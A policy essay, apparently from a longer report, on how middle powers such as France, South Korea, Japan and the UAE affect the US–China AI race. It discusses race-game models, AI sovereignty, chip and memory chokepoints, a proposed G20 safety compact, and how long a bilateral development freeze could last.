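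The answer is clearer when every developer knows the others' capabilities, because then only the runner-up affects the leader's safety level. If the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival, enmity is 1, and one unit of capability equals three months, the leader chooses a safety level of two thirds. A third developer eight months behind doesn't change that level, but one that enters a month behind the leader cuts it to one third. A French or Korean lab would have to pass several Chinese and American companies to have that effect.

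Followers may still be careless themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. A two-person game is weak evidence about a company that sells to banks and ministries, but South Korea's competition, which eliminates teams about every six months, puts its developers under similar pressure.

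### Two countries, or a few companies

Most analysts treat the race as a duopoly, and the distribution of money and computing power supports that view. BCG put Mistral's revenue, valuation and total capital at roughly 2% of OpenAI's in early 2026. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no coalition of middle powers can come close to American spending on AI.

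Some treaty designers also focus on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a pact whose governing council begins with only those two countries, because their participation matters most to any agreement on AI.

The best model from outside the United States and China halved its lag behind the leaders during 2026. This only slightly weakens the view that the race is between those two countries, because staying within a year of the leaders takes far fewer resources than catching up with them.

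A better objection is that the race may be within one country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the US–China race is largely a fiction, promoted mostly in the West, and that the real race is between companies based mainly in the United States. The October scores fit this view, because the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were far closer to each other than to the best Chinese model. If only the runner-up matters, OpenAI has more effect on how careful Anthropic is than all the Chinese labs combined.

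However, governments act on what they believe. The same paper quotes journalists who said that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. If the US government loosens its rules because it fears China, all the American companies speed up, even if no Chinese lab is close enough to win. American officials don't seem to have used Mistral or the Korean teams as a reason to hurry. "Duopoly" is therefore a better description of the rival that politicians worry about than of who could finish first.

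### Independence without a frontier model

Others accept that third countries won't win the race but argue that they don't need to, because their models give buyers a supplier that neither superpower controls. In their view, these models are also too far behind to make anyone develop AI faster.

Cohere's president for Asia-Pacific told 장 (2026), in *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화*, that countries such as Canada, Germany and South Korea could build a meaningful alternative if they worked together. An industry source in the same article described the concerns that Cohere and Mistral appeal to when selling their models: American law can oblige American companies to hand over data, and Western customers fear security problems with Chinese models.

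The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models made this case much stronger. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, Winter-Levy and two colleagues write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). According to Brookings, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

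OhmyNews reports that South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in August that export controls were becoming a reality, and that national security and economic sovereignty made a strong home-built model more urgent.

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that a second-best model solves this problem. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes foreign users in June as collateral damage of a domestic dispute about cybersecurity. He argues that if the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, a country that doesn't own one is at the mercy of those that do, and owning a lesser model is "sovereignty theatre". By that standard, Large 4 and all the Korean models count as sovereignty theatre.

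Winter-Levy acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how much better the best systems are than the cheap ones. He calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios for middle powers. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the means and the motive to ration access, and a model eight months old gives little protection. If the gap is small, such a model is a good substitute. The premium is large for scientific work and much smaller for some security tasks, on which Large 4 did well.

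Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models are nearly free and close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general model. But it argues that price isn't decisive for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where regulators may refuse a Chinese system at any price. It therefore recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries share large training runs and computing power, control their own applications, and use foreign open models wherever that is safe.

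Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years by its own estimate, while existing European and national funding could provide tens of billions. It would also still rely on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, for example, depends on Nvidia processors, and Washington could respond to a middle-power bloc with new licence conditions.

The claim that these models don't speed up the leaders seems mostly right. A company with 2% of OpenAI's revenue takes few customers from it. Open publication might speed the leaders up a little, since American labs can read Abu Dhabi's technical reports.

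### More developers and more danger

The opposite view is that every capable developer adds risk, wherever it ranks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of many actors can take a dangerous step, so the least cautious decides for everybody. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of taking such a step, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two developers and about 40% with ten.

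Counting projects overstates the danger, because almost none of the 72 projects could have built a dangerous system. The relevant number is how many developers are near the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) still put Mistral and Cohere below the frontier on estimated compute.

A more basic disagreement is about where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose advancing technology raises the risk of a disaster. The risk depends only on the leader's level, however close the rival is. On that assumption, a developer eight months behind adds no danger. The assumption suits loss of control, where the first system past some unknown threshold does the damage. It doesn't suit misuse, and Fudenberg and Koh say that the risk in their model comes from developing the technology, not from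 using it. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model that is capable enough and has no safeguards, so the number of downloadable models matters and the lag only delays the problem.

Mistral's defenders can reply that better Chinese models are already available to download, so releasing another model changes little. This is mostly true for general ability but less true for cybersecurity, where Large 4 was among the strongest open models. The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, the French, Korean and Emirati models would be among the best available to download, and their developers' decisions about release would matter much more.

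More developers also make an agreement harder to keep, because each one is another to watch and trust. How much harder depends on what they can see of each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop at a definite point if they immediately see each other stop and know each other to be rational, and the argument extends to more than two firms. If news of a rival's stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until the disaster happens. If each strongly suspects the other of being the kind that never stops, they always race until the disaster. Developers who publish weights and training logs, as the Abu Dhabi institute does, are at least easier to watch than a company with a secret model.

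### Chips, money, markets and diplomacy

Many strategy papers argue that middle powers should look for influence elsewhere. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025) recommends that they find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around it. Winter-Levy concludes that such chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario.

BCG lists some of these assets:

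- South Korea makes roughly 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which goes into virtually every AI chip that TSMC packages.
- Britain's Arm licenses the designs behind about half of the general-purpose processor power at the largest cloud companies.
- India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic.
- The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners.
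- Japan's SoftBank has invested more than $60 billion in OpenAI.

SoftBank's investment is about 17 times as large as Mistral's September funding round. Japanese money has therefore probably done more to speed up the race than any model from outside the United States and China. South Korean memory probably has too, because Nvidia could hardly ship its AI chips without it.

Some authors want middle powers to use their position to help one side. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* says they should ask for continued access to frontier AI in return for helping the United States beat China. Chatham House describes the UAE's alignment with Washington as a strategic choice made from strength. *Digital swing states*, in Hindustan Times, instead recommends that a bloc such as India, France and Japan build enough capability to threaten a switch to open-weight models whenever Washington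 restricts access. That plan requires good open models, so the bloc's influence would depend partly on which models are available.

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks much of this "leverage" is surrender. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks Leicht's proposal that European industry combine its data and expertise with American frontier models. She expects this to deepen American control. In November, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* added that Europeans were being told to accept almost any terms for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies.

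Her warning applies better to factory data than to memory, because a lab may not need more data once it has trained on it, while chip makers need new memory every month. Leicht himself conceded in June that economic interdependence doesn't truly bind the current American administration. Brookings advises against using supply chains as a threat, since that would invite a confrontation, and prefers to let mutual dependence encourage restraint.

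Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, propose that middle powers try to lead in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Success in that contest depends more on good institutions than on developing AI quickly, so it gives the leading labs little reason to cut precautions, apart from the extra customers it brings them.

The remaining way for other countries to affect the race is diplomacy. Britain has no frontier lab but will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four guardrails: people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check them, and AI serves the public good. G20 leaders would agree to it in Manchester on 27–28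 November 2027, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports.

The obvious obstacle is Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the remark, and also that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Britain can therefore offer testing expertise that Washington has chosen not to fund.

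The G20 also has a record of agreeing on AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents since 2016 that found no language of race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. But the AI principles it adopted in 2019 are non-binding, and the American and Chinese labs have sped up since then.

### How long a pact between two countries would hold

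The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing down. In September they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 19 November in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", a term that BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) doesn't define. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese news agency's version, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

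The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier. As reported, none of these agreements limits training or covers developers in other countries.

Suppose the two governments went much further and froze their best models in December 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 was about 19 points ahead of Mistral Large 4 on Epoch's scale. Third countries would need 16 months to close that gap at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or nine and a half months at the pace they managed between April and October 2026, about 2 points a month. They would therefore catch up some time between September 2027 and April 2028. A French or Korean lab, which the freeze would not bind, could then pass the frozen models.

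The strain would begin earlier, because in the race game the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up comes within one unit, which equals three months under the assumption above. American and Chinese labs would therefore start to worry after six and a half to 13 months.

A freeze could lengthen these periods, because followers depend on methods and open models that the leaders publish, and it would reduce both. If the yearly saving in compute fell from sixfold to threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 25 months to catch up instead of 15. The US government could also lengthen them by blocking chip sales, since Mistral, Upstage and the Abu Dhabi institute all train on Nvidia hardware. That would slow these developers but not stop them, because nobody can recall chips already delivered. Japan and South Korea plan to buy 37,500 Nvidia chips between them.

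A freeze still has some value even if others later catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety level. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races, and the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level until either the safety level or its rival catches up.

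A follower that closes the gap therefore adds no danger until it reaches the frontier, and safety research can continue in the meantime. Suppose the frontier is six months of full-speed work above the safety level and safety research moves at half that speed. Safety research then needs 12 months to catch up. A follower eight months behind would reach the frontier four months before that, and the pact would need a third member for those four months.

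The 2025 draft agreement for a pact led by the United States and China requires assurance that nobody else is advancing AI either. Its council is expected to admit states with significant power over AI, but is meant to stay small so that it can react quickly. On current evidence, the first additions would be France, South Korea and the UAE, with Japan to follow if Noetra succeeds.

Burnham's compact would reach most of these countries, since France, South Korea and Japan are G20 members, as are the United States and China. The UAE is not, so Abu Dhabi would have to sign separately. The compact would also address a weakness that Fudenberg and Koh identify. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The compact's duties to report risks and admit independent testers would shorten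 that delay.
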